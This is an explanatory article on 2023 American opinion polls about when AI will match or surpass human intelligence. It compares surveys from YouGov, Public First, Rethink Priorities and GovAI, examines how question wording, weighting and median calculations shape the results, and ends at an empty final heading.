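# Public expectations of human-level AI in 2023 opinion polling

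## What the polls asked and how to read them

In 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, pollsters in the United States, Britain and several other countries asked the public whether and when artificial intelligence (AI) would match or surpass human intelligence. Commercial polling firms ran some of these surveys, and research groups interested in AI policy ran others. Most took place online, typically with one or two thousand respondents.

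The American answers alone are hard to reconcile. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the nonprofit's summary of its own polling, gives a median forecast of two years for "artificial general intelligence". (The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order.) *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), the British firm Public First's report on its March poll of Americans, gives a median of 2030–2039 for human-level AI. In early April, the American firm Morning Consult asked about the AI tools that people could already use, and 70% of adults thought those tools definitely or probably capable of "achieving artificial general intelligence" (*National Tracking Poll #2304010*, 2023).

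So a reader could come away believing that Americans thought human-level AI was two years off, a decade off or already here. It is unlikely that opinion swung that far in a few months. The pollsters asked about different things, offered different answers to choose from and left different people out of the count. News about AI was also arriving quickly, sometimes in the middle of a poll:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
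- 8–19 March 2023: Public First polls 2,052 American adults. OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March.
- Late March 2023: More than 1,000 technology leaders sign an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on certain large systems for at least six months.
- 3–6 April 2023: Morning Consult polls 2,203 American adults and reminds them of the letter in the question itself.
- May–July 2023: Sentience Institute surveys 1,099 American adults.
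- 30 May 2023: AI researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

Human-level AI means AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to learn and do any mental task a person can. "Narrow" AI, by contrast, works fairly accurately only within a specific set of parameters, as Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* explains. A chess program is narrow, however well it plays. Many writers use "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably, though the first emphasizes how good the system is and the second how many things it can do. Superintelligence means AI far more intelligent than the most capable people.

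A pollster who wants a date has to ask about one level of AI ability, because a respondent can reasonably give a different date for each. Someone might expect AI to do most office work by 2030, to match people at everything by 2060, and never to far surpass the best human minds. If the question mentions only "advanced AI", nobody can tell which of those three answers the respondent gave.

Choosing a term doesn't settle its meaning. Morning Consult told respondents that AGI was the ability to "perform any tasks that a human is capable of", which taken literally would include physical work. In the Sentience Institute survey, written up in full as *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) deliberately left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined to record how people responded to the terms alone. Their respondents put AGI two years away and human-level AI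 five years away, which is hard to explain if they took the two terms as near-synonyms.

Researchers who do write a definition can still choose different standards. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, asked Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human" (reproduced in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI*, 2022). AI Impacts (2022), a group that studies the future of AI, used the same term in a questionnaire for AI researchers, but its definition required machines to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is stricter because it covers every task and adds a condition about cost, so one would expect it to produce later dates even if experts and the public agreed about everything else. The difference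 matters when comparing a public median with an expert one, as Dupont and colleagues did with an expert forecast of 2059.

### Four kinds of question

Some pollsters asked only whether AI would ever surpass people. On 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people" (YouGov 2023, *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will ...*). The question is easy to answer, but the responses don't show when people expect this to happen, because someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 can both choose "very likely".

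Other polls asked for a decade. Public First (2023) asked when an AI, whether a computer program or a robot, was "likely to be first developed that is as smart as a human". Respondents chose among eight periods, from 2023–2029 to after 2200, or said that it had already happened, that it never would, or that they didn't know. The earliest period covers seven years, most of the next few cover ten, and one covers a century. A list like this also gives people who have never considered the question some idea of which answers are sensible.

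Sentience Institute asked for a number of years and let respondents enter any figure. This avoids suggesting an answer, but it takes more thought, and many people will presumably give a round number such as 5 or 10.

The remaining approach is to fix the date and ask for a probability. The 2018 survey did this, and its median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Only this format lets people express how unsure they are. The results are also easy to misquote, since a headline that Americans "expect" such machines by 2028 would omit how close 54% is to even odds.

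Morning Consult asked about tools that already existed, so its question fits none of these four types. It overlaps with the "already" answer that YouGov and Public First offered, but a respondent could think ChatGPT capable of *achieving* AGI after more development without thinking that it had done so. The 70% is therefore weak evidence that most Americans believed human-level AI had arrived. When Public First offered that belief as an explicit option, 28% chose it.

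### Panels, weights and "don't know"

All of these surveys ran online, and the 2023 polls drew on opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. YouGov (2023) rewards its panel members with points. Sentience Institute recruited through several panels, including those of Ipsos, Dynata and Disqo.

The alternative is a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. These samples cost more. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review with the same title as Public First's report, looked at how 112 studies of opinion on AI had found their respondents. They found that 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some effort to make them representative, and 43% used online samples with no such effort. Most of the studies in the underlying database are academic, so commercial polls may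 differ. The 2023 polls above did make some effort to be representative.

The usual correction is weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. Public First used a method called raking, in which the pollster adjusts the weights to match the population's mix of ages and sexes, then race, then education, then state. Each step slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the pollster repeats the cycle until they all hold at once. The adjustments can be large. Public First's American sample had 134 Hispanic respondents, while a representative sample of that size would have had about 378, so each counted on average as nearly three people. The 1,494 white respondents counted as 1,230.

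Weighting can only correct for the characteristics the pollster weights by. People who join online panels may also be keener on technology than others of the same age and education, which would leave the weighted result biased. There is some sign of this. In March 2023, a third of Public First's respondents said they had used ChatGPT. The title of a report that year from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling, ends "few have tried it themselves". People who had tried ChatGPT would plausibly also answer questions about the future of AI differently.

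The polls also differed in whether they let people say they had no view. In Public First's poll, 17% chose "don't know". Morning Consult's AGI question offered only four answers, from "Yes, definitely" to "No, definitely not". Four in ten of its respondents had just said they had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about AGI, but they still had to choose a side. Of the 70% who said yes, most chose "probably". When Morning Consult asked in August, for the news site Axios, whether humans or AI were smarter, 28% said they didn't know or had no opinion, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it gives an idea of how much uncertainty a forced choice can hide.

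### Margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which a result would vary by chance from one sample to the next. Pollsters usually state it at 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 samples in 100 would land within that distance of the true figure. For a simple random sample it is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the share giving an answer, *n* is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier that corresponds to 95%. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so pollsters quote that case. With 1,000 respondents it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 points.

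The difference between two polls is subject to chance error from both. These errors sometimes cancel, so the margin of error for the difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins. For two polls of 1,000 people, each with a margin of 3.1 points, it is √(3.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.4 points. If one poll finds 50% agreeing and the other finds 54%, the 4-point difference could be due to chance alone, even though it exceeds either poll's own margin.

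The same formula gives small subgroups a wider margin of error, so their results are less reliable. Public First interviewed 290 people aged 18 to 24, so a result for that group alone has a margin of nearly 6 points.

Weighting widens the margin of error somewhat, because a sample in which a few people count for a lot is only as precise as a smaller unweighted sample. YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023) on ChatGPT, from January, had 1,000 respondents and a stated margin of 3.7 points, compared with 3.1 from the formula for a simple random sample. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), from June, had 2,000 respondents and a stated margin of 2.6 points, compared with 2.2 from the formula. An allowance for weighting would explain both gaps. The January poll's stated margin is what a simple random sample of about 700 people would give. The loss of precision can also be tiny. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality,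 and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), the institute's main survey of that spring, had 1,169 respondents and an effective sample of 1,109, because the recruits already resembled the population fairly closely.

The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel doesn't have, and it ignores the effect of question wording. Both are larger problems than the sampling error it measures. For YouGov's 20,810 respondents, the formula gives a margin of 0.7 points. That is good reason to trust that the result wasn't a fluke of who answered that day, but it doesn't show that a differently worded question would have produced the same figure.

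### Medians

The median is the usual way to summarize forecasts of dates, because a few answers like "10,000 years" would distort an average. But the median depends on whose answers are counted. Suppose nine people give these answers, in years: 0 (it has already happened), 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, never, never. The median is the fifth answer, 5 years. Leaving out the two "never" answers lowers the median to 3 years, the fourth of the seven that remain. Sentience Institute's medians leave out the "never" answers, so they describe only the people who think the event will happen.

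When the answers come in bands, the analyst adds up the shares from the earliest band onward until the total passes one half, and the median lies in the band where that happens. Public First's American results make a good worked case. "Already" took 28%, 2023–2029 took 14%, 2030–2039 took another 14%, later dates and "never" together took 26%, and "don't know" took 17%. (Rounding loses the last point.)

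"Don't know" answers can't be ordered by date, so the median is calculated without them. That leaves 82 points, with the halfway mark at 41. "Already" and 2023–2029 add up to 42, so the median is 2023–2029. If the analyst also drops the "already" answers because they are not forecasts, 54 points remain and the halfway mark is 27. The 2023–2029 answers make up only 14 points, and adding 2030–2039 brings the total to 28, so the median moves to 2030–2039.

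Dupont and colleagues give the median for the same American poll as 2023–2029 in their summary and 2030–2039 in the body of the report. They may have treated the "already" answers differently in the two places, or 2030–2039 may be a drafting error, since it is also the median in Public First's British report.

Even the earlier median falls only narrowly before the 2030s. Among all respondents, 82% gave an answer and 42% chose a date before the 2030s. That is 51% of those who answered, with a margin of error of more than 2 points, so another sample of the same size could easily have put the median in the 2030s.

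## American answers before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT is an obvious possible explanation for why so many Americans gave early dates in 2023. If it was responsible, Americans polled before its release in November 2022 should have given noticeably later dates. The most useful evidence comes from a 2018 survey and two series of YouGov polls that began before the release and continued after it.

### The 2018 survey

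Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed the 2018 survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and YouGov ran it online. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and reduced them to a sample of 2,000 that matched the population on sex, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers, partly by how people had voted in 2016.

In this survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) meant outdoing the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. As an example of such tasks, Zhang and Dafoe mentioned "subtle common-sense questions such as those that travel agents would ask". They told people to ignore work that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. Then they asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter with the results, gives these figures for the whole sample:

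| HLMI by | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 54% | 70% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 80% | 97% |

Respondents disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance of HLMI by 2028 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 70% or more.

The survey's best-known number, the median of 54%, probably comes from a respondent who answered "don't know". Almost every other median and quartile in the table is 30%, 50%, 70% or 88%, so respondents probably chose from a short list of ranges and the researchers recorded the middle of each. No range seems to have had 54% as its middle. But 54% is the mean, and GovAI's usual practice was to replace "don't know" answers with the overall mean before calculating summary statistics. The figures for people without a computer science or engineering degree support this reading, because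 their median is also 54% although their own mean is 55%. If the reading is right, leaving out the "don't know" answers would move the median to 50% or 70%, which would still be at least even odds within ten years.

People with a computer science or engineering degree were a little more doubtful, especially about the long run. Their median estimates were 50% for 2028, 70% for 2038 and 73% for 2068. This group had only 195 people, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

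So some Americans already had short timelines more than four years before ChatGPT. We can't tell whether timelines were even shorter in 2023, because the 2023 polls asked different questions. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution about AI, found that 54% of American voters expected AGI within five years, according to AI Impacts. The matching 54% from 2018 is a probability rather than a share of people, so the two figures aren't comparable.

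Another 2018 poll is a reason not to rely too heavily on GovAI's result. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked 2,021 people how likely robots were to "take over most human activities" within 30 years. Nineteen percent thought it very likely and 33% somewhat likely, while a quarter weren't sure. AI Impacts reads this as implying much longer timelines than GovAI's survey did. Taking over human activities is arguably a bigger step than being able to do economically relevant tasks, since people might choose not to hand the work over. Even so, the Brookings poll alone would suggest that the public was fairly cautious in 2018.

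### The public and AI researchers

Zhang and Dafoe had both worked on an earlier survey of AI researchers, which was a natural comparison for their own. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that the combined forecast of researchers surveyed in 2016 was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061.

To put the public's answers on the same footing, Zhang and Dafoe had to turn three probabilities per person into a probability for every year. For each respondent they chose a smooth curve *F*(*t*), the chance of HLMI within *t* years, from a family of curves called gamma distributions. They picked the one that minimized

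(*F*(10) − *p*₁₀)² + (*F*(20) − *p*₂₀)² + (*F*(50) − *p*₅₀)²

where *p*₁₀, *p*₂₀ and *p*₅₀ are the three probabilities that the respondent gave. Averaging the curves at each year then gave one forecast for the whole group. For the American public, that average reached 50% in 2026, 35 years ahead of the researchers.

The gap depends on where the researchers are from. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. The American public therefore expected it about 20 years sooner than the Asian researchers and more than 60 years sooner than the North American ones.

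Part of the gap could come from the researchers' stricter definition of HLMI, which covered every task and added a condition about cost. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained much, because they thought the gap was too large and had also found it in a July 2017 pilot survey that used the researchers' definition. Zhang repeated the point about the pilot survey in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology.

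But the definition GovAI prints for the pilot describes computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", able to complete tasks or make decisions as successfully as the average person. That is much easier to satisfy than the researchers' definition. If people saw this wording, the pilot can't show how the public would have answered under the stricter one.

Zhang and Dafoe recruited the pilot's respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Their median probability of human-level AI was 44% within 10 years, 62% within 20 and 83% within 50. All three figures are lower than the 2018 medians, but the samples were of different kinds, so the difference doesn't show that opinion changed over the year.

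The argument from the size of the gap is stronger, and a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which GovAI cites, supports it. AI experts in that study gave a median date of 2061 for a 50% chance of HLMI, while non-experts, who were readers of a news article about AI, gave 2039. The public probably did expect HLMI sooner than most researchers did, but how much sooner is hard to say because the two groups answered questions about different machines.

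### YouGov's robot tracker

Pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly to show whether opinion changed when ChatGPT arrived, so a single survey in 2018 isn't enough. The data publisher Our World in Data writes in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) that comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare. It names two YouGov trackers among the few sources, one about jobs and the other about whether robots will surpass human intelligence.

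Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) sets out how the second tracker works. Twice a year since January 2021, YouGov has asked between 1,001 and 1,085 American adults which of these they most agree with:

- Most robots are already more intelligent than people
- Robots will be capable of surpassing human intelligence at some point in the future
- Robots will never be capable of surpassing it
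- None of the above
- Don't know

Four waves of the survey took place before ChatGPT's release, on 7 January and 1 July 2021 and on 6 January and 30 June 2022. Seven followed, on 5 January and 29 June 2023, 4 January and 27 June 2024, and 2 January, 26 June and 31 December 2025. Our World in Data charts the results for all adults and separately for men, women and four age groups.

With samples this small, most changes between waves in such a chart are noise. After a modest allowance for weighting, a share near one half must move about 5 points between two waves before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and a share near one tenth must move about 3. Eleven waves make ten neighboring pairs and, with five answers in each, 50 comparisons, so two or three changes would exceed a 95% margin by chance even if nobody in the country had changed their mind.

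Pooling waves makes the comparison much more precise. The four early waves together contain about 4,000 people and the seven later ones about 7,000, which reduces the margin of error on the difference to roughly 2 points. Comparing the three 2025 waves with the four early ones can show whether a shift lasted, with a margin of just under 3 points.

It also matters which answers change, because a headline about "belief in superhuman robots" could describe two different shifts. If "already" gains as much as "in the future" loses, people have changed their view of today's machines, but the share who think machines can surpass us has stayed the same. A fall in "never" would mean that fewer people rule out robots ever surpassing us.

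The word "robots" is a bigger problem than the sample size. ChatGPT is a program that writes text, so someone who thinks of a robot as a factory arm or a walking machine could be astonished by it and still give the same answer about robots as before. The first option also refers to "most robots", which is an odd standard for any technology, because a person who believes that the best AI system is smarter than any human has no reason to think the same of most robots.

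Many Americans associated AI with robots even nine months after ChatGPT's release. When YouGov asked in August 2023 what type of AI first came to mind, robots were the most common answer at 20%, followed by text generation tools at 13% and chatbots at 10%, according to AI Impacts.

The reverse association is less certain. In a 2018 experiment reported in GovAI's *Appendix C*, Zhang and Dafoe randomly showed respondents one of four terms, including "robotics", and asked which products used that technology. The term clearly affected how many people picked Google Search, Google Translate or industrial robots, but not how many picked social robots. Some people who saw "robotics" failed to pick industrial or social robots, which suggests that they weren't reading closely. Americans evidently didn't treat these terms as interchangeable, so the tracker may miss some of the effect of a chatbot. Measuring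 how much it misses would require asking half of a sample about "robots" and the other half about "AI".

### Computers and people, 2022 to 2024

YouGov's other series avoids robots and, from 2023, asks for dates. Each April it polled at least 1,000 American citizens about new technologies. YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2022) came seven months before ChatGPT's release, YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023) almost five months after it, and YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2024) a year after that. All three included a question about computers becoming more intelligent than people:

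| Answer | April 2022 | April 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers already are | 15% | 27% | 30% |
| Likely (2022), or any future date (2023, 2024) | 47% | 39% | 36% |
| Unlikely (2022), or never (2023, 2024) | 22% | 15% | 15% |
| Not sure | 16% | 18% | 20% |

In its article on the 2024 poll, YouGov reported that the number of people who think computers are already more intelligent than people had doubled since 2022. The figures do show a doubling, and the 12-point increase in the first year is about three times what chance would explain, but YouGov changed the question after 2022. In 2022 it asked how likely computers were to "eventually become more intelligent than people". In 2023 and 2024 it asked "by when, if ever" this would happen.

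The difference in answer options could easily affect the share of people who chose "already". On a list of dates, "already" naturally comes first, and YouGov's published results list it first. On the 2022 list, it comes after four degrees of likelihood. Someone who thought in 2022 that computers had overtaken us might well have stopped at "very likely", taking it as the strongest form of agreement.

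YouGov's big poll of 3 April 2023 is a check because it kept the likelihood format and came only a couple of weeks before the dated version. It asked about AI, whereas the 2022 poll had asked about computers. According to AI Impacts, 6% answered "already", 57% likely and 23% not likely. In total, 63% thought that AI had overtaken people or probably would, compared with 62% for computers in April 2022, when 22% thought it unlikely.

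When the format stayed the same, the overall balance of opinion barely changed after ChatGPT's release, and the "already" share was lower. The lower share may be due to the switch from "computers" to "AI". Computers have beaten people at arithmetic for decades and at chess since the 1990s, so "already" is easy to justify when the question is about computers. This comparison is also imperfect, but it is much closer than the one behind YouGov's "doubled", and it makes a large real increase seem unlikely.

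From 2023 to 2024 the wording didn't change, so that comparison is clean, although both polls came after ChatGPT. The "already" share went from 27% to 30%, well within the margin of nearly 5 points for the difference. "Never" stayed at 15%. Here are the dates that people chose:

| Period | April 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 6% | 2% |
| 2025–2049 | 13% | 16% |
| 2050–2099 | 11% | 11% |
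| 2100–2199 | 5% | 3% |
| 2200 or later | 4% | 4% |

The fall in "before 2025" answers is the only change clearly larger than chance, and it happened because that period had 20 months left in April 2023 but only eight a year later. The median answer is in the same period in both years, 2025–2049 excluding "not sure" answers and 2050–2099 excluding both "not sure" and "already" answers. These periods are so wide that the median could have shifted by a decade or more within them.

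Public First also found little change when it repeated its American poll a year later, despite constant AI news and better models for people to try. The share who thought AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s was 55%, compared with 56% in 2023.

### Awareness changed more than expectations

In YouGov's April polls, the share of people who said they had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2023 and 46% in 2024. The share who had heard nothing at all fell from 15% to 10% and then to 4%. The wording of the question stayed the same throughout.

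A difference between the samples might explain some of this. YouGov weighted its 2022 poll by how closely people followed the news but didn't list that among its weights in 2023, so the later sample may have included more people who follow the news closely. YouGov also asked about fifteen other technologies in all three years, from cryptocurrency to lab-grown meat, which provides a rough check. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who had heard "a lot" about them rose by an average of 3 points, compared with 14 for AI. Between 2023 and 2024, it fell for all fifteen, by an average of 5 points, while AI gained another 5. An unusually well-informed sample therefore can't explain why AI became so much more familiar.

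Answers to the best-matched questions about what people expected from AI changed little between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2024, even though millions of people learned a lot more about it in that time. This is puzzling if ChatGPT gave the public its short timelines. Perhaps most people already had a rough expectation, taken from films or from decades of talk about thinking machines, and the news did little to change it. Or their expectations may have been so loose that their answers depended more on the question than on the news.

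Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University asked nearly 500 Americans in March 2021, and a different group of nearly 500 in April 2023, whether it was possible to build a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. The university's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that belief in this possibility was stronger in 2023, and that the difference was statistically significant.

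Google had closed the survey service that Jones and Skiena used for the first round, so they ran the second on Prolific, a site where people sign up to take part in research. Prolific users may think about AI differently from the people Google reached. But if they were more enthusiastic about AI in general, their other answers should have shown it too. Instead, support for building such a system didn't change significantly, and opposition to giving it human rights grew. I would expect a change of audience alone to affect the answers more uniformly, but two samples aren't enough to be sure.

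The evidence for more recent years again comes from different questions. In its 2026 results, Gallup reports that Americans increasingly view AI as comparable to people, but not better. In July 2026, YouGov asked whether AI was better or worse at thinking than each of 14 well-known people, and for 13 of them more Americans chose AI than the person. AI led Donald Trump by 52% to 19% and Barack Obama by 37% to 27%. These answers depend on what people think of the politicians. They suggest that comparing AI favorably with a particular person had become ordinary by 2026, but without the same question from 2022, they don't show when this changed.

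### What a before-and-after comparison can show

If a tracker with constant wording did find a jump between 30 June 2022 and 5 January 2023, ChatGPT would be a plausible cause, but the jump would reflect everything that happened in those six months. The Sentience Institute, whose own surveys found shorter timelines for sentient AI in 2023 than in 2021, also points to other events of 2022, including the launch of the image generator Stable Diffusion and Google engineer Blake Lemoine's suggestion that current AI might be sentient. By the next wave, in late June 2023, GPT-4 had been released, and the letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction had been published. ChatGPT's success probably caused much of the attention that those later events received, so it isn't obvious which of them should count as separate causes.

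The timing doesn't show whether ChatGPT changed opinion either. On 5 January, ChatGPT had been available for only five weeks. AI Impacts reports that a Monmouth University phone survey of 805 adults at the end of that month found that 60% had heard of ChatGPT or something similar. A large minority therefore still had nothing to react to. If ChatGPT did change opinion, the change would probably have built up over 2023, and a gradual rise is much harder to attribute to one product than a sudden rise.

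A gradual rise might also have started before ChatGPT's release. YouGov's April series has only one poll from before then, too few to tell a jump from a trend already under way. The robot tracker is better for this purpose because its four early waves would show a steady climb, although they cover only 18 months.

There is no comparison group that ChatGPT didn't reach. YouGov's British tracker doesn't provide one, since Britons got ChatGPT at the same time. Comparing Americans who used it with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who rushed to try a new chatbot probably already had higher expectations of AI. The fifteen other technologies worked as a comparison for awareness because YouGov asked the same question about each of them, but it asked when a technology would become more intelligent than people only for AI.

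Unchanged percentages can also hide changes of opinion. If ChatGPT impressed one person in ten enough to switch from "never" to "in the future", while its mistakes pushed another one in ten the opposite way, a fifth of the population would have changed their minds but the percentages would be the same. A pollster could detect this only by asking the same people again.

The cleanest test of ChatGPT's effect would have been an experiment in December 2022. A pollster could have taken a sample of people who had never seen ChatGPT, shown it to a random half, and then asked everyone when they expected human-level AI. But this would have measured the effect of one demonstration, which may be quite different from the effect of hearing about AI every day for a year.

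## Will AI become more intelligent than people? Two American polls of April 2023

The easiest way to ask about AI overtaking people is to leave out the date, as YouGov did on 3 April 2023 when it asked 20,810 American adults how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people". That is about ten times as many people as Public First or Morning Consult interviewed that spring. Of these adults, 27% answered very likely, 30% somewhat likely, 14% not very likely and 9% not at all likely. Another 6% thought that AI already was more intelligent, and 15% didn't know. (Rounding adds a point.)

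Later that month, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked a different sample almost the same question, with a different list of answers. The two polls mostly agree, even though the figures people usually quote from them are 57% and 67%.

### YouGov's one-day poll

The 57% combines the "very likely" and "somewhat likely" answers, as AI Impacts does in its list of surveys. This majority is fairly soft, since "somewhat likely" was the most common answer and only a third of respondents thought that AI either was very likely to overtake people or already had.

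The poll's three questions asked first about intelligence, then about the proposed six-month pause in AI development, and then about the possibility that AI would end the human race. The pause question mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Reading that phrase first might have led respondents to picture a more powerful kind of AI and think it more likely to surpass human intelligence. Because the intelligence question came first, the phrase could not have influenced its answers, although the open letter had been in the news for days and some respondents must have heard of it.

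The intelligence question could still have affected the answers that came after it. People who have just considered whether AI will become more intelligent than them may take the idea of extinction more seriously. YouGov received feedback about the first poll on social media and from journalists, and on 7–11 April it ran a second poll of 1,000 people without the intelligence question. The answers about extinction were almost the same, so the question probably hadn't distorted them much. Because the second poll left the intelligence question out, YouGov has only one set of answers to it from that month, which makes the Rethink Priorities poll more useful.

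### The Rethink Priorities poll

Rethink Priorities described its poll as a conceptual replication of YouGov's work, which means studying the same thing with somewhat different methods to see whether the result depends on the details. It rewrote the questions on several topics, but for intelligence it kept YouGov's wording, apart from shortening "artificial intelligence (AI)" to "AI", and changed the answer options. It asked about intelligence because many worries about AI may depend on whether people expect AI to rival human intelligence.

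The researchers recruited 2,523 adults through Prolific and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. Prolific's users aren't a cross-section of the country, so the researchers adjusted the results using multilevel regression and poststratification. They used the sample to estimate how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and then predicted the answers of people with each combination of those characteristics. To get the national estimate, they averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of American adults with that combination.

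That list leaves out time spent online, an obvious omission because everyone on Prolific uses the internet. Rethink Priorities couldn't add internet use to the model, so it made a second set of estimates using ordinary weights that included it. The two sets differed little, if at all.

Neither poll covers people who are never online, who were about 7% of American adults in 2021 by the Pew Research Center's estimate. Even if all of them thought it not at all likely that AI would overtake people, the 67% would fall only to about 62%.

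The date of the Rethink Priorities poll is unclear. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives 14 April in the summary and 21 April in the appendix. Its main text also calls the findings a snapshot as of 21 April, but *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), the edition dated 22 May, gives 14 April in that sentence, so the earlier date is more likely. Either date puts the poll within three weeks of YouGov's.

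The estimates were that 67% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, more than 40% thought it at least highly likely, and 15% thought it not at all likely. AI Impacts gives the full set of answers:

- It already is: 10%
- Extremely likely: 15%
- Highly likely: 19%
- Moderately likely: 22%
- Only slightly likely: 15%
- Not at all likely: 15%

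### Why 57% and 67% are compatible

Most of the gap disappears once both figures count the same people. Rethink Priorities' 67% includes those who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, while YouGov's 57% leaves them out. Rethink Priorities doesn't state this in its summary, but "extremely likely" and "highly likely" add up to only 34%, so its "more than 40%" must include the 10% who answered "already". Adding the 6% in YouGov's poll who thought the same to its 57% gives 63%, which is the figure to compare with 67%.

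The remaining 4 points are more than chance would usually produce with samples this large. The number of people without an answer probably explains some of them:

| | YouGov | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Already, or at least somewhat or moderately likely | 63% | 66% |
| Less likely than that | 23% | 30% |
| Don't know, or no listed answer | 15% | about 4% |

(The 66% is the sum of the rounded answers; Rethink Priorities' own total is 67%.)

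Rethink Priorities found larger shares on both sides of the question than YouGov did, because far fewer of its respondents were undecided. Among those who took a side, however, the share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was reasonably likely to become so, was slightly lower in Rethink Priorities' poll (69%) than in YouGov's (73%).

The answer options also encourage people who are unsure to respond differently in the two polls. YouGov offered four degrees of likelihood, two on each side, so anyone who picked one had to lean one way or the other. Rethink Priorities offered five, with "moderately likely" in the middle. People with no firm view could easily choose that option, and the 67% counts everyone who did as expecting AI to become more intelligent than people. Counting only half of them would reduce the figure to about 56%.

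In one poll, 15% of respondents chose "not at all likely", compared with 9% in the other. The difference may come from the next answer on the scale, which was "only slightly likely" in the first poll and "not very likely" in the second. Some skeptics who would have been comfortable with "not very likely" may have chosen "not at all likely" to avoid conceding any likelihood.

These labels are imprecise. Neither pollster asked people to attach a percentage to "somewhat" or "moderately", and "moderately likely" could mean 30% to one person and 60% to another. The polls do support the rough conclusion that in April 2023, nearly two thirds of American adults thought AI had overtaken people or had a reasonable chance of doing so, and fewer than one in six ruled it out.

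### The same question in 2025 and 2026

YouGov (2025) asked 1,132 people the question on 5–7 March 2025, and YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people between 31 March and 2 April 2026.

| Answer | April 2023 | March 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already is | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 27% | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 30% | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| Not at all likely | 9% | 9% | 14% |
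| Don't know or not sure | 15% | 17% | 19% |
| *Already or likely* | *63%* | *60%* | *54%* |

Between 2023 and 2025, the "already" share doubled, while the two "likely" answers fell from 57% to 47% combined. The total for all three answers fell by only 3 points, which is within the later poll's margin of error of 4 points. Neither change alone is enough to tell whether Americans had become more skeptical. The simplest explanation for both is that some people who had expected AI to overtake us now thought that it had.

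Sampling error can't explain the doubling, since the margin of error on the 13% is a little under 3 points. But YouGov's two polls also differed in ways other than their dates.

The 2023 poll covered adults, while the later ones covered only adult citizens. This difference can't explain much, because non-citizens make up less than a tenth of American adults. Even if none of them had answered "already" in 2023, the share of citizens who did would have been only about 7%.

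The 2025 sample was about one eighteenth the size of the 2023 sample, which makes the 2025 figures less precise but doesn't bias them up or down.

The order of the answers is a more serious problem. YouGov's published results list "already" fifth in 2023, below the four degrees of likelihood, and first in 2025 and 2026. If respondents saw the answers in that order, the change probably raised the "already" share, as in YouGov's April polls about computers. People answering on a screen also tend to favor the top of a list.

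In 2023 this question was the first of three. In 2025 it was the seventh in the published part of a long survey, after questions about how often people used AI and how much they trusted it.

The Rethink Priorities poll gives another reason for caution. It found 10% answering "already" in April 2023. From that starting point, the rise to 13% in 2025 is about as large as chance could produce, and it had disappeared by 2026. Rethink Priorities' sample and answers differed from YouGov's, so its 10% isn't a better starting point than YouGov's 6% from the same month. But the share doubles only if the comparison starts with YouGov's poll, which makes the doubling weak evidence that many Americans changed their minds.

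### The fall in 2026

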